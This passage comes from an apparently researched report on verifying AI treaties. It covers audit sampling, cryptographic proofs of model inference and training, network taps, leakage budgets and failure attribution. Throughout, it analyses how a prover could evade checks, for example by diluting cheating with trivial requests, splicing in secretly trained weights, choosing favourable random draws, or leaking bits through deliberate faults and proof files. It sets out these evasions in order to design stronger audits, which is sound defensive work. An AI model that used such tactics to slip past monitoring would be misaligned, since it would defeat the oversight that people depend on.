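Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm can greatly increase the number of samples an auditor needs. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages hide data, an auditor needs about 460 samples to be 99% sure of drawing at least one of them. If the auditor needs 100 such messages to raise an alarm, the number rises to 12,460.

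*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a running score instead, much like the pooled test for hidden data in replies. The auditor accuses the company only if the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of a false accusation below 5% for the whole audit. Two governments would probably want a much lower limit, which would require a higher threshold and more evidence.

### What counts as one record?

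Cankaya recommends sampling small units, such as single forward passes. Suppose a prover runs 1% of its requests on an unapproved model, and each request takes 2,000 passes. Then 1% of the passes also run on that model, so checking 300 random passes is as likely to catch the violation as checking 300 whole requests. Checking passes also takes far less computing, though each replay still has to process the text that came before.

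If the prover alters only one token in each of those requests, just 0.0005% of the passes are false. The auditor would then need to check about 600,000 passes, as many as 300 whole requests contain. Small units therefore greatly reduce the amount of checking when a violation fills the whole job, and add little otherwise. They are unsuitable for detecting forbidden uses, because one token rarely shows what a reply was for.

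Checking small units can also miss a false final result. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an operator who skips work from one who does all the work but reports a different answer. Random checks of the intermediate steps catch the first operator, but the auditor must recompute the final answer to catch the second.

For training, the unit checked is usually a step or a segment between two checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026) calculates that replaying 29 random segments catches at least 95% of runs in which 10% of the segments are fabricated. But a prover that secretly trained better weights elsewhere might insert them between two checkpoints and do the rest of the run honestly, so that only one segment is false. In a run of 1,000 segments, a sample of 29 would miss that segment 97% of the time.

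The two states also have to agree on what p is a share of. If it is a share of requests, the prover can dilute its cheating by sending itself trivial requests. Nine trivial requests for every real one would cut the false share to a tenth of its original value. Selecting records in proportion to the computing time each request used would largely prevent this, but the auditor would first need a reliable measure of that time.

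### Who draws the sample?

The prover must commit to all of the records before learning which ones the auditor will select. In Cankaya's design, the verifier chooses the records, which satisfies this condition. But the prover can't tell whether the choice was random, and the verifier might use the pattern of its choices to send hidden instructions to its own cluster in the auditing environment.

The two sides could instead draw the sample with the coin-flip protocol that the network taps use. The side that reveals its number second can work out the result beforehand and refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the sample, so the treaty would have to count a refusal as a failed audit.

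A public source of random numbers avoids that problem. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use a network of independent operators that jointly publishes a new random number every three seconds. Their method works as follows:

1. The data's owner hashes every item and signs the list of hashes.
2. The owner registers the list with several independent servers, which record when it arrived.
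3. A random number that the network publishes a few seconds later determines which items the owner must reveal.
4. Anyone can repeat the selection and check the revealed items against their hashes. A missing item counts as a failure.

The draw is fair if at least one of the required servers is honest and not too many of the network's operators collude. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a similar rule for individual jobs. The rule combines the hash of each job's receipt with a public random number and selects the job if the result is below a threshold. Anyone can recompute the result, so nobody can secretly audit more or fewer jobs than agreed.

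A dishonest owner might still try several draws and keep the most favourable. In one of Karamuk and colleagues' examples, an owner has 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, and must reveal 100. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all the bad items. If the owner can secretly register five versions of the list and show only the most favourable draw, that chance rises to 88%. The servers therefore accept only one list under each agreed name, and the auditor later queries them to see what the owner registered, in case the owner has abandoned an unfavourable draw.

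Cankaya's taps make this trick much harder, because the prover can't submit several versions of traffic that they have already hashed.

### Checking risky records more often

The auditor can improve the chance of catching a forbidden request by concentrating on records more likely to be false. Suppose 1% of the 17 billion requests look risky, and the auditor uses half of the 11,000 daily checks on them. If all 170,000 forbidden requests are in the risky group, the daily chance of catching one rises from 10% to 99.6%. If none are, the chance falls to about 5%.

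That tradeoff seems worthwhile, but a prover that knows the criteria will try to make its forbidden jobs look ordinary, and in Cankaya's design it also writes the manifest that the verifier chooses from, so some checks must remain completely random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes auditing whether people understand the work that AI does in a laboratory, also recommends combining random and targeted selection. It calculates that 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail, but that warning signs become important when failures are rarer.

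Targeting is especially useful for training records. Shavit suggests that the prover might disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, to help the verifier choose which segments to replay. An unusually large jump could expose weights inserted from another run. But he notes that researchers found ways to fool an earlier scheme that selected segments by a rule of thumb. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a targeted check for poisoned training data, in which the auditor needs to verify only the first block of the calculation at each training step.

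### Work that left no record

All these calculations put an upper limit on the share of false entries in the record, but they don't cover work that was never recorded. Karamuk and colleagues note the same limitation in their own method and compare it with elections, where a random sample of ballots can test the count but a separate audit must establish that no ballots are missing.

The network taps provide part of that separate check, but only for traffic that crosses a tapped cable. If a twentieth of the machines secretly trained a model without sending anything over a tapped cable, the auditor could check all 17 billion requests that day and find nothing wrong.

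## Could cryptographic proofs replace the auditing environment?

The auditing environment exists because somebody has to repeat the prover's work, and whoever repeats it sees the prover's data. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this. The prover would process the challenged records on its own machines and send the verifier a file that it could not feasibly have produced if its claims were false. The verifier would need no computers near the confidential data. Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback. Proofs of which model produced a reply came much closer to being practical in November 2026, but proofs for full training runs still exist only as a design.

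### What a proof shows and what it hides

The prover shows that it knows some secret data w for which

C(x, w) = y

Here C is a public computation, x is its public input, and y is its public output. The verifier learns nothing about the secret input w beyond what x and y already imply. For a chatbot reply, C is the model's calculations, x is the customer's question, y is the reply, and w contains the weights. The proof also ties the weights to a hash published earlier, so the prover can't substitute another model.

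Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat it. Suppose the prover claims that table P is the product of tables A and B. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with P × r, which almost never match if P is wrong. If each table has 16,384 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes 4.4 trillion multiplications, while the check takes 0.8 billion. Proof systems apply similar random tests to numbers that the prover has committed to but keeps hidden.

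A treaty audit would have to hide the conversation as well as the weights. In the two newest systems, FlashProve and Sable, the checker can read the question and the reply, but a treaty verifier has only a hash from the network tap. The prover would therefore also have to prove that the hidden text matches the hash and that an agreed screening program found nothing forbidden in it. Proving the match looks practical. Based on figures from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it would take one accelerator about nine seconds for a 300-token reply in 250-byte wrappers. Screening would need a second proof covering the inspector model's calculations, and the result would be no more reliable than that model.

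### How many proofs can a fleet afford?

Cankaya bases his estimate on zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, one accelerator can produce about 108 proofs a day. The sample of 11,000 records a day comes from using 100 accelerators, which are 0.05% of his example fleet of 200,000.

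Frontier models are much larger. Cankaya assumes that proving time grows with the square root of model size, so a proof for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long, but this looks optimistic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion weights, while the square-root rule would predict about 590 seconds based on the time for 13 billion. The time roughly doubled from the smaller model to the larger, which suggests that it grows at least in proportion to size, although the two measurements may have used different hardware. If growth is proportional, 100 accelerators could produce only about 108 proofs a day for a model 100 times larger, instead of 1,080. A day without a failed proof would then rule out only a false share above 2.7%, instead of 0.28%.

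Newer systems have made this less of a problem:

| System | Model | Proving time on one accelerator | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | About 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |

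Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that rate, 100 accelerators could prove about 930,000 requests a day. That is over 80 times Cankaya's figure, for a model with 30 times as many weights. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

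Generating a proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much accelerator time as running the model normally. That is far too much to do for every request, but proving a sample of one request in a million would add little to the total.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, but the average request in Cankaya's fleet has about 2,000. By default, each proof checks only one generated token. An option checks every token of a reply but doesn't require each to be the model's top choice.

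Sable covers whole replies and up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs gradually reveal the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak them, which would take less than two days at 11,000 proofs a day.

### Proofs of a slightly different model

These systems work on whole numbers, but AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, which sometimes chooses different words from the original. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version disagreed with the original's top choice at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. FlashProve's developers also scored 192 replies generated by ordinary software. None matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

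An auditor could tolerate the differences, but a prover allowed to differ at 7% of positions could hide more data than under ordinary replay, where fewer than 2% of honest tokens fail to match. The operator could instead serve the whole-number model to customers, which is how Sable is meant to be used. On two newer models, Sable's version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Sable also proves that the software chose each token using a seed fixed in advance, while FlashProve can't check random choices.

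The remaining option is to reproduce the original chip's rounding inside the proof, which Cankaya calls an open problem.

Proofs are therefore best suited, for now, to a rule that only approved models may run. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, reports that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. Developers also have a commercial reason to build such proofs, since they would reveal tampering by insiders.

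### Proving a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published their design in June 2026. It relies on Merkle roots. A Merkle root is a single hash computed from a tree of other hashes. It commits a developer to a whole dataset, but the developer can later prove that one item belongs to the dataset without revealing the rest. The protocol works as follows:

1. **Commitment.** Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed specification of a training step. The specification includes the model's architecture, number formats and order of additions. The developer can also commit to limits, such as a maximum number of operations.
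2. **First proof.** The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one complete training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. **Running record.** At every later step, the accelerators hash six tables of numbers from each layer of the model and add the hashes to a chain. Network taps separately hash the messages between servers.
4. **Challenge.** The auditor committed to a secret random number before training began. Once the chain is complete, the auditor signs its last link and reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
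5. **Repetition.** The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the chosen step and gives the results to a public checking program as private input.
6. **Proof.** The program confirms that the results match the earlier hashes, then recalculates a random selection of entries. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and found no errors.

Unlike FlashProve and Sable, this design would prove the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually performed. The program splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and checks that the chips multiplied, added and rounded correctly. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the small equations that make up a proof.

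The shortcut with the random list r doesn't work here, because rounding would make the two sides differ even for an honest developer. The program has to check entries one by one, and checking them all would take too much computation, so it checks a sample of 4,605 per table. The chance of missing a table with 1% false entries is then about 10^-20.

Nobody has yet proved a full training step of a language model in this way. The closest result is *VeriLoRA* (2025), which proved a step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds, using whole-number arithmetic. Other systems prove only the result of training, such as *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves that hidden weights reach a claimed score on test text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that the computation needed for such a proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run. But because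 the proof doesn't cover the run itself, it can't show whether the developer stayed under a compute cap.

### Why the cost estimates differ so much

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their protocol would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run at the scale of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. They contrast this with an estimate reported by Baker and colleagues in 2025 that zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them, a factor of millions, doesn't show how much the protocol improves on zero-knowledge methods.

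The developer would incur the 2% to 10% overhead during training even if nobody ever asked for a proof. Most of it comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, and hashing adds 0.5% to 1.5%. The 500,000-fold figure is an estimate for existing methods, which prove the computation itself.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost of their proofs separately. With 1,024 accelerators, checking one operation would take about 20 seconds and cost $12, while checking a full step would take about seven hours and cost $14,000. About 10,600 checks, most of them small, would cost $326,000. Checking 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen full steps would cost $7 million to $14 million, which could more than double the total overhead.

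Even the full-step price seems to cover only part of a step, because it is calculated for 2,048 tokens. A run of this size divided into 100,000 steps would process about 150 million tokens per step. Proving only 2,048 tokens from every step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training run.

Most of the saving therefore comes from checking very little of the computation. An H100 does about 200 trillion multiplications and additions in one second of training. If each operation takes 90 constraints and one accelerator can prove a million constraints per second, that accelerator would need about 18 billion seconds to check them all.

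Verifying a compute cap would take fewer checks, because under-reporting leaves other traces. If the model were wider than declared, its weights wouldn't fit the committed tables. Extra layers would change the volume of traffic, and extra steps would produce more messages than the record accounts for. If the developer used twice as much data as declared, seven random checks would have a 99% chance of exposing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this smaller audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

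A deployable proof of concept is estimated to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specialised chips. That estimate depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out how to change each weight, was done correctly. The initial goal is to do this for a model with only a million weights, and failure could force a redesign of the whole protocol.

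### What the training design leaves out

The design covers the first stage of training for a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token. It does not yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models;
- reinforcement learning;
- training across several data centres;
- traffic between accelerators inside one server;
- collusion between the developer and whoever controls the taps.

As with replayed segments, a single false step would probably fall outside the sample. An auditor who checked 1,000 of 100,000 steps would miss it 99% of the time.

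### Why proofs still need a witness

A proof can show that a calculation is correct, but not that a particular machine did it or that the machine did nothing else. A prover could produce a valid proof that an approved model answered a question about a lease, while the data centre sent out propaganda. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer could also invent a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never took place.

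The taps provide independent evidence of which messages crossed the cables. If a proof has to match the hash of one of those messages, the prover can't choose a convenient calculation to prove afterwards. Zero-knowledge proofs could therefore replace the computers in the auditing environment, but not the taps, the guards or the checks for hidden work.

Matching training messages to proofs is difficult in practice. The software that carries numbers between accelerators splits them up in ways that depend on its settings, and often sends partial sums instead of finished results, so someone would have to set a standard format. The taps would also need to hash at least 400 gigabits a second, and building an open, formally verified device that can do this is another of the 13 problems. As a stopgap, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest network cards that sign their own hashes, but rivals would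 then have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

### Can the model's design stay secret?

Most proof systems, including FlashProve, hide the weights but reveal the architecture, because the list of equations to check follows the model's structure. A developer might consider its architecture almost as valuable as its weights.

Cankaya cites a method that commits to the architecture instead of publishing it and reveals only the model's approximate size, but the method works on convolutional networks, an older type used mainly for images. In the training protocol, the specification is a private input to a checking program that works for any supported model. The auditor would learn the number of layers and the model's rough scale, and the volume of traffic at the taps would give similar clues.

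Proofs could also leak information in other ways. Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights, as Infobae notes. If a rival has sabotaged the chips that produce the proofs, the chips could also hide stolen data in the files, because a proof contains a lot of random-looking data. At 19 megabytes each, 11,000 proofs a day come to about 207 gigabytes. If sabotaged chips could fill all of that with stolen data, a one-terabyte model would leak in five days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to compress each training proof to about 200 kilobytes, and at that size the same theft would take about 15 months.

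## How much must the audited party reveal, and what if a check fails?

Every audit design reveals something to the verifier, even if it is only that a check passed. Evidence that a state is keeping its promises may also help a rival attack it, a problem arms-control scholars call the transparency-security trade-off. The trade-off is especially difficult when a check fails, because an honest prover may have to open more of its records to show that the failure was innocent.

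### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

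Suppose seismometers recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspecting three at random would give a 3% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give a 7% chance. Inspectors could improve the odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but seismology alone could not show that seven visits were enough and three were not. Each extra visit also gave the other side another opportunity to spy.

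That fear was reasonable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted. The same concern arose over the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. Before the United States left the treaty in 2020, critics argued that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure.

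### What the prover wants to hide

An AI prover has at least six kinds of secret, and the designs expose them to different degrees:

| Secret | Network taps and auditing environment | Zero-knowledge proofs | Signed reports from AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Verifier receives hashes, but its cluster handles the weights inside the enclosure | Usually hidden, though Sable's proofs gradually reveal them | Verifier receives a hash |
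| Training data | Same as for weights, for the sampled steps | Verifier receives a hash | Verifier receives a hash |
| Algorithms | Design and settings enter the enclosure | Most systems reveal the model's architecture | Verifier receives a hash, but full logs could reveal more |
| Users' messages | Clusters read the sampled conversations and release a verdict | FlashProve and Sable show them to the checker; a treaty version would have to hide them | Not needed to identify the software |
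| Military uses | Clusters read the sampled jobs; traffic volume may hint at others | A proof could show only that a job passed screening | A program's hash might identify a known military program |
| Total capacity | Taps and resource accounting give a good estimate | The proofs hide it, but the taps they rely on do not | Verifier can count the chips that report |

It is hard for the audited party to keep its computing capacity secret, because the verifier needs to know it for resource accounting. Daley warns that a monitor could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security.

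Revealing where chips are is a related problem. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all the chips are. They describe hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips without being able to locate them accurately. This hardware would be difficult to combine with Cankaya's taps, which rely on guards and inspectors at the site.

The trade-off applies only to information that the verifier doesn't already have. A commercial data centre with 200,000 accelerators is visible from space, so admitting inspectors reveals little about its location. If a small military cluster is inside an ordinary building, its location may be the main secret. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

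Past treaties suggest that verification is harder when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain that when the two uses look alike, states need either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. A missile silo is easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may be producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might learn the civilian industry's trade secrets. An AI data centre is easy to find but, as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell what it is being used for.

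### Does better analysis mean better spying?

Daley argues that software good enough to detect a forbidden training run can also infer sensitive information from apparently harmless compliance data. A series of signed totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power readings, the data might reveal when the next model is due. The prover must also consider what a rival's future software could infer from data the rival collects today.

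This could produce a feedback loop. A prover that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the verifier with more doubt. Better analysis reduces the doubt but also lets the verifier learn more from the remaining data, so the prover wants to restrict access further. Vaynman adds that the verifying state can't easily calm such fears by explaining how its analysis works, because the methods are secret.

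Designs that release only a verdict break part of this loop. In Cankaya's auditing environment, the analysis runs inside a sealed enclosure, using programs that both sides have approved, so a better inspector program can detect more violations without sending out more information. Each extra check also reveals much less than an extra visit would have in 1963. A seventh inspection would have shown foreign officers another piece of Soviet territory, whereas the 11,000th passed check of the day gives the verifier almost no new information about the prover's secrets.

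The rate at which the verifier receives hashes from the taps could reveal how busy the site is. Suppose a site sends out 200 million tokens a second at full capacity, with one token per packet and 100 packets per hash. The verifier would then receive 2 million hashes a second. If the rate fell to 1.2 million, the verifier could infer that the site was running at about 60% of capacity. At a site that serves the armed forces, a sudden rise might warn of a military operation.

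One remedy would be for the taps to combine each hour's hashes into a single Merkle root, so that the verifier receives one hash an hour however busy the site is. The verifier could still challenge a record by its position, such as the one 37% of the way through the hour, and the clusters would find it. The prover's public manifest is another source of clues, but it is optional.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) similarly warns that even tightly limited outputs from commercial services contain information derived from users' data, and argues that users should be able to inspect each disclosure. In a treaty audit, the prover would see every outgoing message, but its customers would not.

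*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes removing all digital equipment from warhead measurements so that nobody has to vet it. An AI audit can't easily do the same, because the auditor needs computers to read text and run models.

Supporters of cryptographic methods are more optimistic. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That may be true of the proof itself, but a rival could still learn about capacity from the taps. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) also cites earlier results showing limits on which computations an auditor can check quickly when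 a program consults an outside source that the auditor can't see into. These limits apply even without a privacy requirement.

### A budget for faults

A sealed enclosure can still leak information through faults. The clusters must agree before they release a verdict, so a sabotaged cluster belonging to the verifier can't send out data of its choice. But it can signal one bit to an accomplice outside by deliberately causing a fault, as a sabotaged tap can.

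If the accomplice also learns which check failed, the fault carries more information. A single fault could be in any of 11,000 daily checks, so its position conveys about 13 bits. The agreed limit on faults must also allow for accidental ones. If one check in 100,000 fails by accident, a site that makes 330,000 checks a month will average about 3.3 accidental faults a month. With only accidental faults, the site would exceed a limit of eight in fewer than one month in 100.

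The most that the verifier's cluster could leak depends on this limit and on how the environment reports its verdicts:

| Reporting | Faults allowed in a month | Most it could leak in a month | Time to leak a 256-bit encryption key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each check separately | 8 | 131 bits | 2 months |
| Each check separately | 1 | 18 bits | 14 months |
| One combined verdict a day | 8 | 23 bits | 11 months |
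| One combined verdict a day | 1 | 5 bits | Over 4 years |

These are upper bounds, since accidental faults would garble the message. The limit on failures can't be much lower than the accidental fault rate, so more reliable equipment would also protect secrets better. The environment would have to release its verdicts at fixed times, because a delay can carry information too. It would also have to count retries, since each gives a sabotaged cluster another chance to send a signal. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries, if any, the two sides should accept.

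These amounts are tiny compared with the leaks that a verifier might tolerate from the prover's own servers, where a limit of 1 kilobit a second would allow 86 million bits a day. The prover already owns everything in the building, so a hidden channel mainly helps it retrieve the results of secret work, which usually means moving a lot of data.

Even a few leaked bits could be valuable to the verifier, because it starts with none of the prover's secrets. One bit could reveal whether a site is helping to plan a military operation. Eight bits could identify one of 256 bases, and a 256-bit key could unlock a stolen file that the verifier's spies could not read. Cankaya concludes that practically no leaks to the verifier are tolerable.

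### Keeping users' conversations

The prover keeps original records so that it can answer challenges. Most of them would be private conversations of people who aren't suspected of anything, and spies, police and litigants would want access to them. Keeping the records on the prover's site protects them from the verifier but not from the prover's own government.

Privacy law, by contrast, generally limits how long organisations can keep personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets them keep it only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and gives people a right to have it erased. China's Personal Information Protection Law also calls for keeping it for the shortest necessary period. Both make exceptions where another law requires an organisation to keep data, so the states would probably need to pass such laws before the audit began.

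European courts might not accept audit archives. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep records of who had contacted whom for six months to two years. An audit archive would be more intrusive because it would contain every word exchanged. The court later allowed general retention of communications records for limited periods when a state faces a serious threat to national security. No court has tested whether checking compliance with an AI treaty would justify retention on the same grounds.

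Cankaya cites a much narrower precedent, a US government memorandum that required civilian federal agencies with the most advanced logging to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. The government withdrew the memorandum in May 2026. Storing traffic for a year would mean keeping it about 120 times as long.

Deleting a single conversation would also damage the evidence. Suppose one hash covers 100 packets from several customers, and the law requires the prover to erase one customer's reply. The prover could no longer reproduce the hash to verify the remaining packets, so it would fail a challenge.

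The states could reduce the problem by thinning the archive after, say, six months, keeping one randomly selected group of records in every 1,000 and deleting the rest. Of 17 billion requests made on one day, about 17 million would remain. If 170,000 of the original requests had been forbidden, about 170 would probably survive for future software to find. But a small campaign of 1,000 forbidden requests would leave only one on average, and often none. The thinned archive would still expose some users, so the staff who handle it would need strict rules. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes duties of confidentiality and criminal penalties for leaks.

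### When a check fails

An audit deters little if the prover can blame every failed check on a malfunction, but Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a deliberate violation, and gives the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as an example of acting on ambiguous evidence. He therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end by attributing the failure to error or malice. He leaves the steps themselves open, but the equipment suggests a possible order:

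1. The clusters repeat the check. This reveals nothing about the record's contents and eliminates most temporary faults.
2. If a record doesn't match its hash, the clusters try to repair it. A record of 25,000 bytes contains 200,000 bits, so a computer can reverse each bit in turn and test the result within seconds. If one change restores the correct hash, storage damage is the likely cause and the original evidence is intact.
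3. The auditors check more records from the same machine, software version and period. A bug should affect innocent jobs that used the same software, whereas cheating is more likely to affect jobs with a common purpose.
4. The prover provides maintenance logs, and the two sides send suspect parts to a laboratory.
5. A few vetted experts from both sides read the disputed record inside the enclosure and take no copies out.
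6. If the cause is still unknown by an agreed deadline, the failure counts towards a limit on unexplained failures.

The final step prevents a prover from blaming malfunctions forever. Suppose honest equipment causes an average of one unexplained failure a year, and five in a year count as a violation of the treaty. An honest prover would reach that limit about once in 270 years. If cheating caused another ten failures a year and the prover explained away half of those, it would have about a 71% chance of reaching the limit in a given year.

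Chemical weapons inspections have similar stages. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a request for clarification must answer within ten days. Another member can demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty. If it limits access, it must try to resolve the concern in another way. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. This suggests that an AI treaty needs small, routine steps that governments will actually use, as well as the challenge inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft.

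Attribution can also require outside help. In 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency found traces of highly enriched uranium on equipment in Iran. Iran said the traces had come from imported centrifuge parts. Two years later, after analysing parts from Pakistan, the agency concluded that the evidence supported this explanation for most of the traces. An AI investigation might similarly need a chip manufacturer's records or spare parts, and the manufacturer might belong to one of the rivals.

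Staff may know whether an error was deliberate. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them check their employer's declarations without showing the verifier confidential files. An employee would read the relevant files on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representative could see, then report any inconsistency. This could help expose a false explanation, but a determined state might choose loyal staff and keep everyone else uninformed.

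Some provers will fail a check only because they are inefficient. If an auditor assumes a job should take 1,000 hours and the prover's poor software needs 1,300, the extra 300 look like secret work. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help such provers improve their software, though they acknowledge this would transfer technology to a rival.

Refusing to cooperate is another ambiguous signal. Baker and colleagues explain that in nuclear safeguards, inspectors can presume that a refusal indicates a real violation. But Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq because he feared that they would expose details of the security apparatus protecting his regime. A treaty could punish refusal as a separate violation, without treating it as proof of a secret training run. If refusal went unpunished, any party that was cheating would refuse the steps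 most likely to expose it.

The states must also decide what follows a confirmed violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto resolutions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of AI verification methods, doesn't specify a response to violations and warns that legal and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before technical limits do. Daley suggests graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. These would have to follow quickly, because they can't undo the violation once a state has finished and copied a forbidden model.

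### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable?

Governments can use technical evidence to estimate how much cheating an audit might miss, but not to decide how much to accept. Daley draws this lesson from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state could theoretically muffle a nuclear test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. In the test-ban debates, opponents assumed that this would work well and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised how difficult muffling a test would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

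The same could happen with AI audits. An opponent could correctly point out that a day of clean checks at a large site might miss millions of forbidden requests. A supporter could reply, also correctly, that the checks would probably detect steady cheating on a much smaller scale within a month.

Better tools can still make agreement easier. Harack and colleagues note that states did not accept the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. AI's military value may lead governments to demand much more certainty. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue that verification could expand what China and the United States can cooperate on.

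The 1963 dispute fits both views. If better seismometers had reduced the 100 ambiguous tremors in the earlier example to ten, three random inspections would have had a 30% chance of finding the secret test, instead of 3%. Governments would still have had to decide whether 30% was enough, but Khrushchev's offer would have been more attractive.

Daley recommends joint tests before governments commit themselves to negotiating positions. A panel that both sides trusted could publish how much a system detects and how much it leaks, with margins of error, while keeping methods of evasion secret. An international group of scientists did similar work on nuclear testing for two decades, but that pace is far too slow for AI. Testing would not help if one government expected a small lead in AI to become permanent, because that government would have little reason to accept monitoring.

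## What about AI work in data centres that nobody declared?

A network tap can't monitor a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, so a state could pass every check at its declared sites and train a forbidden model somewhere else.

If developers learn to train large models across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, they could spread hidden capacity across those sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should mainly track chips instead of searching for data centres. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and it would not stand out because about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run classified networks that no government would open to a rival. Fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips, so tracking chips from the factory would give inspectors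 far fewer sites to monitor.

### How complete must a chip registry be?

Suppose the two states keep a registry of every AI accelerator and it omits 1% of them. Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that US production in 2026 amounts to about 6.89 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's B300. One per cent of that is 68,900 chips. Assume that:

- each chip can perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, the speed that Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists for the similar GB200;
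- training achieves 40% of that speed on average;
- all the missing chips are in one place, with fast connections between them.

Together they would perform

68,900 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.2 × 10^19 operations a second,

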